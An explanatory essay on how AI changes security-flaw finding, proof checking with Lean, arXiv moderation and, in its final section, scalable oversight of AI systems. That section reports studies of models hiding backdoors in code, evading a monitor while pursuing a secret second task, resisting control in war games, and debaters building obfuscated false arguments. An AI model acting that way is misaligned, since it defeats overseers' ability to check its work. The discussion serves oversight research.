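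In the August 2025 final, the systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA reports this as 86 per cent found and 68 per cent patched, up from 37 and 25 per cent in the semifinal a year earlier. Those percentages fit a total of 63, the number of challenges given in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 70 planted flaws, which would lower the rates to 77 and 61 per cent. With either total, the improvement in one year was large, but these results are pooled, so each system may have done less well on its own.

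The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and wrote 11 patches for them, all for Java programs. DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per successful task, but several teams could succeed at the same task. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and found 72 different flaws, which is about $5,000 per flaw. In a follow-up round that ended in March 2026, the finalists found another 83 flaws in more than 30 real projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

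### Firefox and Linux

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes 271 of the 423 to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and AI found at least four-fifths of the 423. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning that normal use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. An attacker would usually have to combine several such flaws to get past Firefox's other defences. Some of the fixed flaws were 15 or 20 years old.

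Mozilla's earlier experiments, in which models only read the code, produced too many false alarms to be practical. In its current system, Mozilla tells a model that a particular file contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and build a test case. The system then runs the test and discards claims it cannot reproduce.

Mozilla also benefited from a simpler remedy than searching for flaws. After receiving several reports of the same kind of attack, it had changed Firefox's design to block all such attacks instead of repairing each weakness separately. The logs show that the model tried that kind of attack many times and failed.

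Firefox still had flaws after the April sweep. Version 159, released in late October, had 167 security fixes, according to TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026). EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model also suggested fixes. Neither article gives the age of the flaws, so they could be old ones that earlier models missed or new ones that programmers have added since the sweep.

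Published counts can mislead too. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reports that the official notice for Firefox 150, the April release that fixed the 271 flaws, had only 41 CVE entries because Mozilla grouped many flaws together. Mozilla now gives each flaw its own notice. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that CVE counts alone don't reliably measure security, partly because companies need not assign CVE numbers to flaws they find themselves.

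Reported security flaws (CVEs) in the Linux kernel have also surged. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* (2026) describes a chart by the developer Greg Kroah-Hartman in which CVEs rise from about 500 per release to 1,200 in version 7.0 and nearly 2,000 in version 7.2. The kernel grows by only about 1 per cent per release, so new code is unlikely to explain a fourfold rise. Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026) adds that most of the flaws are low priority and often in old or obscure drivers that few computers load.

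### False reports, then too many true ones

Until early 2026, maintainers mostly complained that AI reports were wrong. An example in Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describes a bug in a function that did not exist and includes an invented record of the crash. Such a report takes almost no effort to produce, but a maintainer has to investigate it before rejecting it.

curl paid rewards for valid reports, which gave people a reason to try their luck. Stenberg first asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but LWN reports that they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning people failed because they opened new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. On 1 February 2026 curl stopped paying rewards and left HackerOne, the website it used to manage reports. It returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards.

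By then the reports had improved. In a post published with *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026), Stenberg wrote that 15 to 16 per cent of reports were confirmed as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the flood. In October, Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026) said that false reports had been practically gone since the spring, although all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI. Ending the rewards may have discouraged careless reporters, but maintainers of Linux and Firefox noticed the same improvement at about the same time, so better models are probably the main cause.

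Accurate reports take longer to handle, and there are far more of them. In his newsletter of 24 October 2026, Stenberg mentions about ten new reports a day, up from three or four a week a year earlier. If each took half a working day to assess, ten a day would occupy five people full-time. Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel maintainer quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), says the kernel's security list went from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day over about two years. The team had to bring in more maintainers.

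*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an email in November that listed 45 reported vulnerabilities in curl from a scan by Anthropic. The maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs with no effect on security, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong, with a suggested fix that would have created the flaw it warned about. The scanner therefore found real problems in 41 of the 45 cases, but most were much less serious than reported. curl has also become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability, which lowers the confirmed share.

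Many of these bugs involve unlikely combinations of settings that no user had run into. Fixing them may make curl tidier without making anyone much safer. Stenberg is considering leaving the programme if future findings are as trivial.

AI has also made security reports harder to read. They now run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves, and the extra work of assessing them offsets part of the gain in finding flaws. In its disclosure policy, the curl project asks people to explain the problem briefly in their own words. It also limits each contributor to two open pull requests at a time.

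### Where the work piles up

At curl, the slowest stage is now assessment, which takes hours to days per report. Fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick. Stenberg's slides include an extreme example from Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000. This assumes that a person checks every finding, but a system like Mozilla's would first discard those it could not reproduce.

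Linux maintainers lose time to duplicate security reports, because many people run the same AI tools on the same code. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes Torvalds, the kernel's creator, calling the security list "almost entirely unmanageable". People spend their time forwarding reports and pointing out that the problem has already been fixed.

Mozilla's test cases make assessment easier, but its engineers still have to write and check the repairs. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), even the first batch of just over 100 bugs led Mozilla to mobilise engineers as it would for a security incident. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort in the spring, and few open-source projects have that many people to call on.

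AI can also write repairs, but how well is disputed. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026) cites a study by the company 1Password of complex flaws that need changes in several places. AI fully repaired them without side effects only 26 per cent of the time. Critics replied that some prompts had asked for the wrong fix or prohibited testing, and that 86 per cent of the patches blocked the attack supplied with the flaw. Both figures can be true, because a patch can block that attack without being a complete repair. A maintainer who wants a complete repair still has to understand the flaw well enough to judge the patch.

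After a project releases a fix, other people have to notice and install it. The US National Vulnerability Database adds severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE entries, which helps organisations decide what to update first. NIST, the standards agency that runs the database, used to aim to analyse every entry but has given that up because of record growth in submissions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes a NIST official, Harold Booth, saying in April that "our backlog keeps increasing too".

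This backlog is good evidence that finding flaws is no longer the slowest stage overall. It does not measure how long users take to install fixes, which matters more because a published fix can show attackers where to look in older versions. Some fixes never reach users. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses flaws that developers have repaired in a project's main code but not in its released versions. Firefox has moved to faster releases, and Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu version of Linux, now issues updates every two weeks (Slashdot, *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs*, 2026).

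curl has taken a riskier step. Since 26 October it has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that more people can help assess and repair them. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) accepts that attackers will also see these flaws slightly earlier, and keeps the serious ones private for that reason.

### Whether the stock is shrinking

Optimists argue that old code contains a finite number of flaws, and each repair leaves one fewer. Mozilla believes defenders will eventually find the flaws in well-structured software before attackers do, according to The Next Web. A developer quoted by LWN suspects that people are reporting Linux bugs faster than programmers write them, and hopes this means a long backlog is being cleared.

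Mozilla also acknowledges the opposite risk, in a passage that a reader quotes in a comment on Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). As AI writes more code, the code may become too complex for people to understand, and bugs may grow more complex at least as fast as tools get better at finding them. The absorption rate would then be 1 or higher, even though searching old code had worked well.

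curl's record so far does not show a shrinking stock. In April Stenberg expected to publish about 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, and by mid-November the project had confirmed 81. A commenter on daniel.haxx.se (2026) predicted in April that serious reports would become occasional again by the end of the year, but in October curl fixed its first high-severity flaw since 2023, along with at least 21 others (*Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg, 2026).

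A single scan that finds few flaws is also weak evidence that few remain. According to AISLE, a company that sells a competing tool, Claude Mythos examined curl's 176,000 lines of C code in May and found only one vulnerability, of low severity. AISLE's own engineers have found 35 over about a year, more than any other group (*A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg, 2026).

Stenberg proposes tracking the age of newly found flaws. If the tools catch nearly everything, they should soon find only recent mistakes, and the average age should fall towards zero. In April, neither the average age nor the number of bug fixes had begun to fall, though he cautions that the data come from a single project.

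However, a fall in the age of the flaws found wouldn't show whether the program was getting safer. Suppose a project finds 40 old flaws and 10 recent ones in a year. The next year, half the flaws it finds are recent. If it found 10 of each, the program is probably safer, but if it found 40 of each, the share of recent flaws rose only because programmers are adding more.

Researchers could separate these explanations by running the same tool, with the same effort, on code from different years and counting the flaws per 100,000 lines. If repeated searches find fewer flaws each time in code from 2015, the stock of old flaws is shrinking. Comparing code from 2026 with code from 2020, when each was the same age, would show whether new code is better or worse. The amount of new code also matters, because if flaw density halves but the volume of new code triples, there are still 50 per cent more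 new flaws.

Duplicate reports could help estimate how many flaws remain, by a method biologists use to count fish. If two independent teams each find 100 flaws and 50 are the same, each team has found about half of all the flaws, so the total is about 200. But teams that use the same AI model are not independent and will tend to find and miss the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low. Planting flaws, as DARPA did, avoids that problem if the planted flaws are about as hard to find as real ones.

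### Fewer new flaws

Projects can also scan changes with these tools before merging them. Mozilla plans to scan each patch as it arrives, and a reader replying to the developer on LWN argues that AI reports will clear a backlog only if new code gets the same scrutiny. Fewer new flaws would then enter the code, and programmers could fix mistakes while they still remember what they meant to do.

Safer programming languages prevent some flaws. Stenberg estimates that a language such as Rust would probably have prevented 14 of curl's 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, or 17 per cent. The other 67 came from mistakes that a compiler would have accepted, such as misjudging what a program ought to do. Developers can rule out more of these by stating precisely how a program should behave and proving that it behaves that way.

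## Proofs that machines check and papers that people must read

A proof that a program behaves as specified can be much longer than the program, and somebody has to check it too. Mathematicians have largely solved this problem for their own work, because they can write proofs in a form that a computer checks step by step. In 2026, AI models produced such proofs for several famous open problems. But most mathematics papers still need human readers, and authors are writing far more papers than before.

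### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. It builds on the strict types that Wirth recommended, which keep a program from putting a word where a number belongs. In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type, so checking a proof means confirming that the object has the right type.

Lean can check a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. Its library defines n as even if there is some r with n = r + r. If a and b are even, then a = r + r and b = s + s for some r and s. The proof supplies the number r + s and a derivation showing that a + b = (r + s) + (r + s). If the author supplied r + 2s instead, the derivation would fail and Lean would reject the proof.

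Only a small part of Lean, called the kernel, has to be right. People and AI models can search for a proof in any way they like, because the kernel applies the same fixed rules to whatever they find. A million-step proof therefore requires no more trust than a ten-step one. By contrast, a human referee who judges each step correctly 99.99 per cent of the time has a 99 per cent chance of judging every step of a 100-step proof correctly, but only a 37 per cent chance with 10,000 steps.

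People still have to read the statement and the definitions it uses. Comparator, a tool listed on Lean's package registry, Reservoir, keeps these separate from the proof, with the statement in a challenge file and the proof in a solution file. An auditor can read the challenge file and leave the solution file to the computer, which can also check the proof with a second kernel in case the first has a bug.

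### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a table of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly. The textbook method takes about n³ multiplications for two matrices with n rows and n columns. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to smaller blocks of a large matrix reduces the total to about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power of n that any method can approach.

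By 2024 mathematicians had shown that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is at most about 2.371, and many expected it to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes two proofs that OpenAI released, one on 2 October 2026 that 9/4 is achievable and one on 24 November that no method can do better. Ignoring constant factors, an exponent of 9/4 means that multiplying tables with 10,000 rows takes about a billion operations, instead of the trillion the textbook method needs.

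The second proof works by contradiction. If some method beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, mathematicians could use it to repeatedly shrink a kind of network that tests whether the words in a list are all different. The paper shows separately that these networks cannot shrink below a certain size, so no such method exists. The proof takes 111 pages and draws on other new papers.

The Lean version has 257,771 lines. A person reading 200 lines an hour would need more than seven months of full-time work to finish it. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that outsiders had rebuilt the Lean version and run it through two separate kernels by 5 December, eleven days after its release. They also confirmed that it skips no steps and assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

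That leaves a reader with a much shorter list of things to check:

- What counts as a method. The challenge file allows programs that add, subtract and multiply, and charges one unit for each operation.
- What counts as success. Each output must equal the right entry of the product as an exact algebraic identity, so a method that works only approximately does not qualify.
- What the exponent means. The file defines it as the greatest lower bound of the growth rates such programs can achieve.
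- How the formal theorem differs from the paper's. The paper also allows division and gives a bound for every table size, and the Lean proof covers neither.

Leaving out division makes little difference to the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that methods over infinite fields, such as the real numbers, don't need it. But to see this, a reader has to know Strassen's result or ask someone who does.

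OpenAI published ten other results on 1 August, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). In September OpenAI's model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can "blow up", giving infinite speeds. Scientific American writes that Lean's certification of this proof "all but guarantees its correctness". Results without a Lean proof have been less reliable. Maier reports that in October OpenAI withdrew three unformalised manuscripts in algebraic geometry after someone found a sign error.

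The absorption rate for checking therefore looks close to 0, because the part that people must read has hardly grown even though the proofs have become enormous.

### When the statement is wrong

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes its statement. It can't confirm that the statement is the one its author had in mind.

Suppose a bank wants to prove that no customer's balance ever falls below zero. Its programmer represents balances as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) and defines the new balance as the old one minus the withdrawal. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers gives 0, because natural numbers can't be negative. The theorem is therefore true, and its proof takes one line. But a customer with $2 can still withdraw $3, in which case the bank loses a dollar.

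A theorem can also be true only because nothing fits its definitions. OpenAI's paper implies that ordinary computer circuits need surprisingly many parts to test a list for repeated words, but the Lean proof covers only the special networks. Go Check Yourself contains a Lean proof of the missing step. A theorem that every circuit for this job is large would be worthless if the definitions accidentally ruled out every circuit that does the job. To check that they didn't, the auditors constructed a working circuit for every word length from 1 upwards. They found that their definition allowed no circuits at length 0. This is harmless here because the theorem concerns long lists, but the kernel would also have accepted a harmful gap of the same kind.

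Finding such mistakes takes someone who knows what the theorem is for. Testing also helps, because a programmer who tried a few withdrawals in the bank example would soon notice the missing dollar.

### What it costs to prove a program correct

The standard example of verified software is seL4, the kernel, or core, of an operating system. It does a small part of what the Linux kernel does. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a proof that seL4's 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. The proof had about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, of which roughly 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into tools and libraries that others could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years. At 20 person-years for every 8,700 lines, proving the Linux kernel's 32.4 million lines of code correct would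 take about 74,000 person-years.

AI has greatly reduced the labour this kind of work requires. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, asked language models to write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny (a language designed for verification), 44 per cent in a version of Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. The tasks were small, and the models are now more than a year old. The matrix multiplication proof is more recent but indirect evidence. It is longer than the seL4 proof, although lines in different proof languages are not strictly comparable, and OpenAI released it less than eight weeks after announcing the upper bound. The labour of writing proofs no longer looks like the main obstacle.

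Specifications may be the harder problem. The most abstract description of seL4's behaviour is about 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of the program. Trusting this proof saves less reading than trusting the proof of a mathematical theorem, because the specification has to cover each of an operating system's many functions. If AI makes it easy to prove larger programs correct, developers may build larger programs, and their specifications will grow too.

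A proof also depends on assumptions about everything outside the program. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. If a processor leaks data through a flaw in its design, a correct program running on it can leak data too.

Many of the properties that overseers care about most are hard to state formally. The table pairs properties that a programmer could write down today with related ones that nobody knows how to define precisely.

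| Can be stated formally | Resists formal statement |
|---|---|
| The program never reads memory outside its own data | The program reveals nothing its users would want kept private |
| The software applies the tax formula correctly | The formula does what Congress intended |
| The bank's capital ratio is above the minimum | The bank would survive the next crisis |
| The chatbot never prints a word on a given list | The chatbot's answers do not mislead people |

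Overseers can often find a formal property close to the one they want. But the people they oversee may then satisfy the formal property and neglect the one the overseers actually want, as with leverage ratios and lists of negative words.

### Two papers a month

arXiv, the world's largest preprint server, publishes papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that submissions are of scholarly interest, but don't referee them. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's own notice, reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two.

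On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month and three active submissions at a time. In its notice, arXiv calls the limit a stopgap. Before AI, papers took so long to write that most authors submitted far too few to trouble the moderators, and arXiv only had to restrain a few people. September's submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

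Gault (2026) quotes arXiv's complaints about "thin papers of narrow scope", single studies split into several articles, and dense papers written by AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says a fairly small share of authors take up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time, and that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result. arXiv had already tried requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and banning people for a year if they submit AI slop. CERN Courier reports that rejection rates have climbed, and that the number of papers held for closer review has climbed faster.

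Submissions rose again in the first month of the cap, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4 per cent more than in September, but because October has an extra day, the daily rate rose by only about 1 per cent. Growth over the previous two years had averaged nearly 3 per cent a month. The cap may have slowed the increase a little, but one month is too short to tell, and most authors had never submitted more than two papers a month.

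Avasthi (2026) objects that the speed at which science enters the record now depends on moderators' time rather than on how much science people are doing. The limit also applies to careful researchers who work faster with AI, and rejected papers count towards it. But the limit also gives authors a reason to combine thin papers. arXiv may then get fewer but longer submissions, which would help moderators only if a combined paper takes them less work than the separate papers would.

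This is mostly a case of authors getting better tools while moderators did not. arXiv says it needs the time to improve its moderation tools, so it is still unknown whether a gain in moderators' own capability would be used up.

### Peer review under the same pressure

Referees have to do more than moderators, since they are supposed to judge whether a paper is correct. *Where will all the papers go?* (Craven, 2026) describes an imagined mathematician who writes every line of a proof herself but finishes in half the time by using AI to search the literature, test her intermediate claims and speed up a program. Craven adds that mathematics absorbed earlier gains of this sort, such as when mathematicians no longer had to search annual volumes of reviews one by one to find an article.

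This gain may be harder to absorb because more papers require more refereeing. If each paper needs two referees and each report takes 20 hours, a mathematician who writes two papers a year would need to referee for 80 hours to do a fair share. If everyone writes four, that share doubles to 160 hours, unless AI also halves the time a report takes.

AI does seem to be reducing the number of mistakes. Tim Gehrunger notes that many colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them. His post *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), on the mathematics and AI blog Proofs and Prompts, also gives figures from a search for counterexamples to claims in arXiv papers.

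| Worst problem found | 656 papers from before August 2026 | 137 papers from August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Clear intent but a literal gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The last figure represents only two papers, so the fall in serious errors could be partly luck. The fall in minor errors is more reliable. But if the authors and the search used the same AI models, the search would tend to miss the same errors the authors missed, and the real improvement would be smaller than the table suggests.

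Some evidence points the other way. ChatAI describes a study in *The Lancet* of 2.5 million biomedical papers, which found made-up references in 1 in 2,828 papers in 2023 and 1 in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. The share is still small, and a program could catch most of these references by looking them up. The number that got through suggests that nobody ran one.

### What the Fields medallists said

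On 11 September 2026, a week after the Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a statement. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, posted it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accept that AI can solve major open problems. They object that AI companies treat problems as a benchmark, whereas for mathematicians solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

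Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight. Mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution, until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that AI companies will announce solutions too quickly for this process, without writing them up properly or crediting earlier work. Their concern is old. Collas (2026) recalls in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that William Thurston, also a Fields medallist, thought mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding instead of how they prove theorems.

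Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, did not sign. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), he agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve. As a boy he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and found a pattern in the differences between successive powers, which later helped him study polynomials. But he thinks mathematicians have always ranged from those who seek understanding in order to solve problems to those who solve problems in order to understand, and he doesn't want to call either group wrong.

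In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), the more critical reply is by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who points out that mathematicians already use theorems they have not fully understood. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. He thinks formally verified AI proofs add to what mathematicians can build on. In the other reply, M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding is the goal but blames universities and journals, which were rewarding the number of papers long before AI arrived. He also questions the assumption that AI's progress will stop at proving theorems.

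Nguyen is right that people can use a result without understanding it. But his example is less reassuring about AI proofs, because the specialists who assembled the classification each understood their own part, while an AI proof may start out with no human who understands any of it.

### How quickly understanding follows

The two halves of the matrix multiplication result suggest how long the delay can be. For the upper bound, it was short. Maier reports that within two months Rafael Pass had found an independent proof and two other groups had extended the result. One of them, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, showed that 9/4 is the best this type of argument can achieve, which requires a good understanding of how it works. Shpilka (2026) published an explanation, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, on 27 October, 25 days after OpenAI's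 paper. The proof of the lower bound is longer and stranger, and by the end of November no specialist had published an assessment of it.

Computer scientist Henry Yuen describes the same gap in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, which discusses a proof by OpenAI's model that extends his own work on games between players who share quantum entanglement. He presumes the proof is correct, partly because there is said to be a Lean version, but expects to need time to digest it. He found OpenAI's account of the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque", with a leap of intuition at the crucial point.

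People can evidently come to understand an AI proof if it matters enough to them. But each proof takes weeks of an expert's time, and a narrow field may have only a few dozen experts. If models produce ten times as many results, experts will have to leave most of them unexplained. AI could also help by writing better explanations, but the kernel that checks a proof can't check whether a reader has understood it.

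### Which of the two oversight needs

An engineer who uses the value of ω in a calculation only needs to know that it is right. Overseers can rely on checking in the same way when they can state a requirement in advance and it is unlikely to turn out wrong. Memory safety is one such requirement. A developer who can prove that a program never reads outside its own data doesn't need to search the code for that flaw, however long the code is.

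Overseers also have to decide what to require and fix problems when a system fails, which takes understanding. An AI model could design a bank's risk calculations and prove that they follow the Basel formula exactly. The proof would not help a supervisor notice that the formula gives risky mortgages too low a weight or, if the bank failed, help anyone work out which part of the formula to change.

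Oversight therefore requires a narrower understanding than the medallists want for mathematics. A supervisor doesn't need to understand the 257,771 lines, but must thoroughly understand the requirement, its definitions and the assumptions about the outside world. These need to be short enough for someone to study properly, but developers have little reason to keep them short if a computer will accept any length.

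## AI systems that oversee other AI systems

Nobody has written a formal definition of an honest answer, so no proof checker can confirm that an AI model gives one. Someone has to judge the model's work instead, and this gets harder as models improve. A person who couldn't have written a legal analysis or a large program may be unable to tell whether it is subtly wrong, and models now produce far more work than people can read.

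Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let human or AI overseers supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Most of these methods use AI models for some of the checking, so an advance in AI gives the overseer both a better checker and a more capable system to check. The overseer ends up better off only if the checker improves more than the system it checks.

### Measuring both sides

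Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. They gave each model two Elo ratings, the kind chess players have, one for its skill as overseer and one for its skill on the opposing side. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the rating of the model it oversees is E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

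p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50 per cent chance, and a rating 400 points lower than the opponent's gives it 9 per cent.

The study then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The slope is how many points of skill in the game a model gains for each extra point of general ability. Suppose the two sides start even and a new generation of models adds 400 points of general ability to both.

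| Overseer's slope | Overseen model's slope | Change in E_G | Change in E_H | Overseer's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +400 | +400 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | +200 | +400 | 24% |
| 1 | 0.5 | +400 | +200 | 76% |

The ratio of the overseen model's slope to the overseer's therefore works much like the absorption rate, and oversight gets worse when this ratio is above 1. However, both models improve because of the same advance in AI, rather than the overseer's improvement causing the other's. An overseer could do better than the slopes suggest by getting access to each new model before anyone used it for anything else.

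Skill does not rise with ability forever. In one test game, players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever says 21 wins. Stronger models play better until they discover that they should leave the total at 1, 6, 11 or 16, after which more intelligence brings no benefit. A ceiling on the skill of the system being overseen helps oversight. A proof checker imposes such a ceiling, because no system, however intelligent, can get a false proof past a checker with a correct kernel.

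### Four games

Engels and colleagues tested four games that resemble real oversight a little more closely. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 general points stronger than the overseer.

| Game | The overseer's job | Side that gained faster | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one player in six who is secretly working against the rest | Overseer | 13.5% |
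| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program contains hidden malicious behaviour | Overseen model | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI under its company's control | Overseer | 9.4% |

Overseers gained faster in three of the four games, yet their success rates are low. The slopes show what happens when both sides improve together, while the success rates in the last column are for an overseer that has fallen far behind. Even the highest rate, 51.7 per cent in Debate, is hardly better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

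The steep slope for Backdoor Code is less worrying than it looks, because it reflects programming ability more than skill at deception. Producing hidden behaviour that works at all is a difficult programming task, and more capable models were better at it. When the hidden behaviour did work, overseers caught it about as often in programs from strong models as in those from weak ones.

The debate result is also less encouraging than it looks. Both debaters count as the overseen side, and if they improve equally their gains cancel out, so we would expect a flat slope. Judges with more general ability did better on three sets of questions but hardly any better on a fourth.

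These are all toy games. In Wargames, for example, a third model narrates the story and decides who won. A model that can describe a plan in a story may not be able to carry it out. The researchers told models to play the hostile side instead of training them to be hostile. The 14 models they used had general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points, so every estimate for a 400-point gap extends the fitted lines beyond the data. Most of the experiments ran between February and April 2025, and current models are far more capable.

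METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tested monitoring on more realistic work. In an experiment described in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), one model reviewed another's actions on software tasks and flagged cases where the other model seemed to be pursuing a second task. The reviewer's accuracy again depended on how strong it was relative to the other model.

### Overseeing in steps

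Developers could close a large gap in several small steps. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then be trusted to oversee a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose both slopes are 1, and overseers have a 400-point advantage in a particular game when the two sides are equally able. Suppose also that the model to be overseen is 800 points stronger in general ability than the best trusted overseer.

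| Number of steps | General gap at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps work best here, because using fewer leaves too wide a gap at each step and using more adds too many chances to fail. Steps help only because the overseer has an advantage in this game when both sides are equally able. If neither side had that advantage, closing a 400-point gap in one step would succeed 9 per cent of the time, and closing it in two steps of 200 points would succeed about 6 per cent of the time.

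The success rates for the four games are low even with the best number of steps, and they are calculated as if each step were independent. In practice, one mistake could make others more likely, because a model that had wrongly won its overseers' trust would then check its successor.

### Debate and arguments that are too long to check

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a method of oversight. Two AI models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person who could not answer it alone decides which model made the better case. They hoped that when the two models are equally able, lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

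Debate could let a person judge arguments far too long to read. If one debater presents a 1,024-step argument that contains a mistake, the other can point to the half with the mistake, then to the half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds, the judge has only one step to check. Doubling the length of the argument adds just one round, so an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can lead the judge to it in an argument of almost any length.

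In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a problem with debate that they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can build a long argument for a false conclusion, with a flaw that would take too much work for anyone to locate, including the debater who built it. The honest debater may have good reason to think the conclusion is wrong, but can only insist that there must be a mistake somewhere. A debater facing a long, sound argument could say the same, so the judge can't tell the two situations apart. The tampered loan pools posed a similar problem, because a seller could easily hide bad loans that a buyer could not find in any reasonable time.

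*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 paper by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, changes the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one probability and argues that it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that smaller claim in the same way until it reaches a claim simple enough for a person to judge.

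Suppose the prover's argument needs 100 smaller claims, and the estimator has reason to think that one of them is false but cannot tell which. Under the older rules, the estimator would have to pick one to attack and would be right 1 per cent of the time. Under the new rules, it can give each claim a probability of 99 per cent. If the prover can't find the flaw either, it has no reliable way to show that any particular estimate is wrong.

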